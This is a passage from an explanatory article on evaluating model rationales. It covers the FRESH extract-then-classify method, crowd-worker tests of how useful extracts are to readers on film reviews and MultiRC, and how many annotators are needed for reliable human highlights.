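The second classifier receives only the extract, so the extract is certain to contain everything it used. On film reviews, this classifier reached an F1 of 0.94 with 30% of the text, compared with 0.95 for a classifier given the full text. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee has limits. It doesn't explain why the system chose an extract or how the second classifier used it. The discarded words can also affect the label indirectly by influencing which words the extractor keeps.

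To see whether the extracts made sense to people, Jain and colleagues asked crowd workers to guess the label from each one and rate how easy it was to read. The workers also judged human highlights and random passages for comparison. The study covered 100 film reviews and 100 items from MultiRC, a dataset in which people decide whether an answer to a question about a text is true. Three workers judged each extract.

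| Extract | Film reviews: correct labels | Readability (1–5) | MultiRC: correct labels | Readability (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human highlights | 99% | 3.82 | 87% | 4.16 |
| FRESH, one passage | 92% | 3.88 | 69% | 3.68 |
| FRESH, separate words | 87% | 3.63 | 65% | 2.50 |
| Random passage | 84% | 3.80 | 65% | 3.49 |

The 92% score on film reviews is only eight points higher than the 84% readers achieved with a random passage. On MultiRC, FRESH's passage was hardly more useful than a random one. The 87% score for human highlights shows that a short extract can contain enough information, so the difficulty of the task doesn't fully explain FRESH's low scores.

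In this comparison, a model can score as well as people by choosing a different passage that is equally helpful. But the comparison measures usefulness to readers, and Jacovi and Goldberg warn against treating users' performance as evidence of faithfulness. FRESH's claim to faithfulness is based on its design instead.

### How much agreement each use needs

In their 2024 survey, Herrewijnen and colleagues ask researchers to justify calling human rationales "gold" and to say what purpose they are gold for. That purpose also determines how much the annotators need to agree.

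| Use of human reasons | Agreement needed |
|---|---|
| Training a classifier | No fixed level. One person's highlights can be enough if they improve results on new texts more than random words do. |
| Finding suspicious words | Most people should agree that a word is not a valid reason. Their highlights of valid reasons can differ. |
| Comparing usefulness to readers | Readers' answers should be consistent enough to show a difference between extracts. The original highlights need not match. |
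| Scoring plausibility against a merged reference | High enough that another panel would rank the models in the same order. |
| Judging faithfulness | No level is enough. Researchers have to test the model. |

Of these uses, plausibility scores depend most on agreement between highlights. If annotators' individual differences are independent, a standard formula predicts how reliability grows with the size of the panel:

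reliability of k annotators = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of a single annotator. In Sullivan and colleagues' study, three people had a reliability of about 0.6, which implies an r of 1/3. The formula then predicts 0.80 for eight people and 0.90 for 18, close to the 0.91 to 0.95 the study found with 18.

For similar film reviews, a fairly stable reference would need about eight annotators per text rather than the usual three. A large difference between two models may still be clear with three annotators, especially if averaged over many texts. The number also depends on the material, so researchers working on hate speech would need to estimate r from their own data. If annotators fall into groups with different views, a bigger panel would only give a more precise average of those views.
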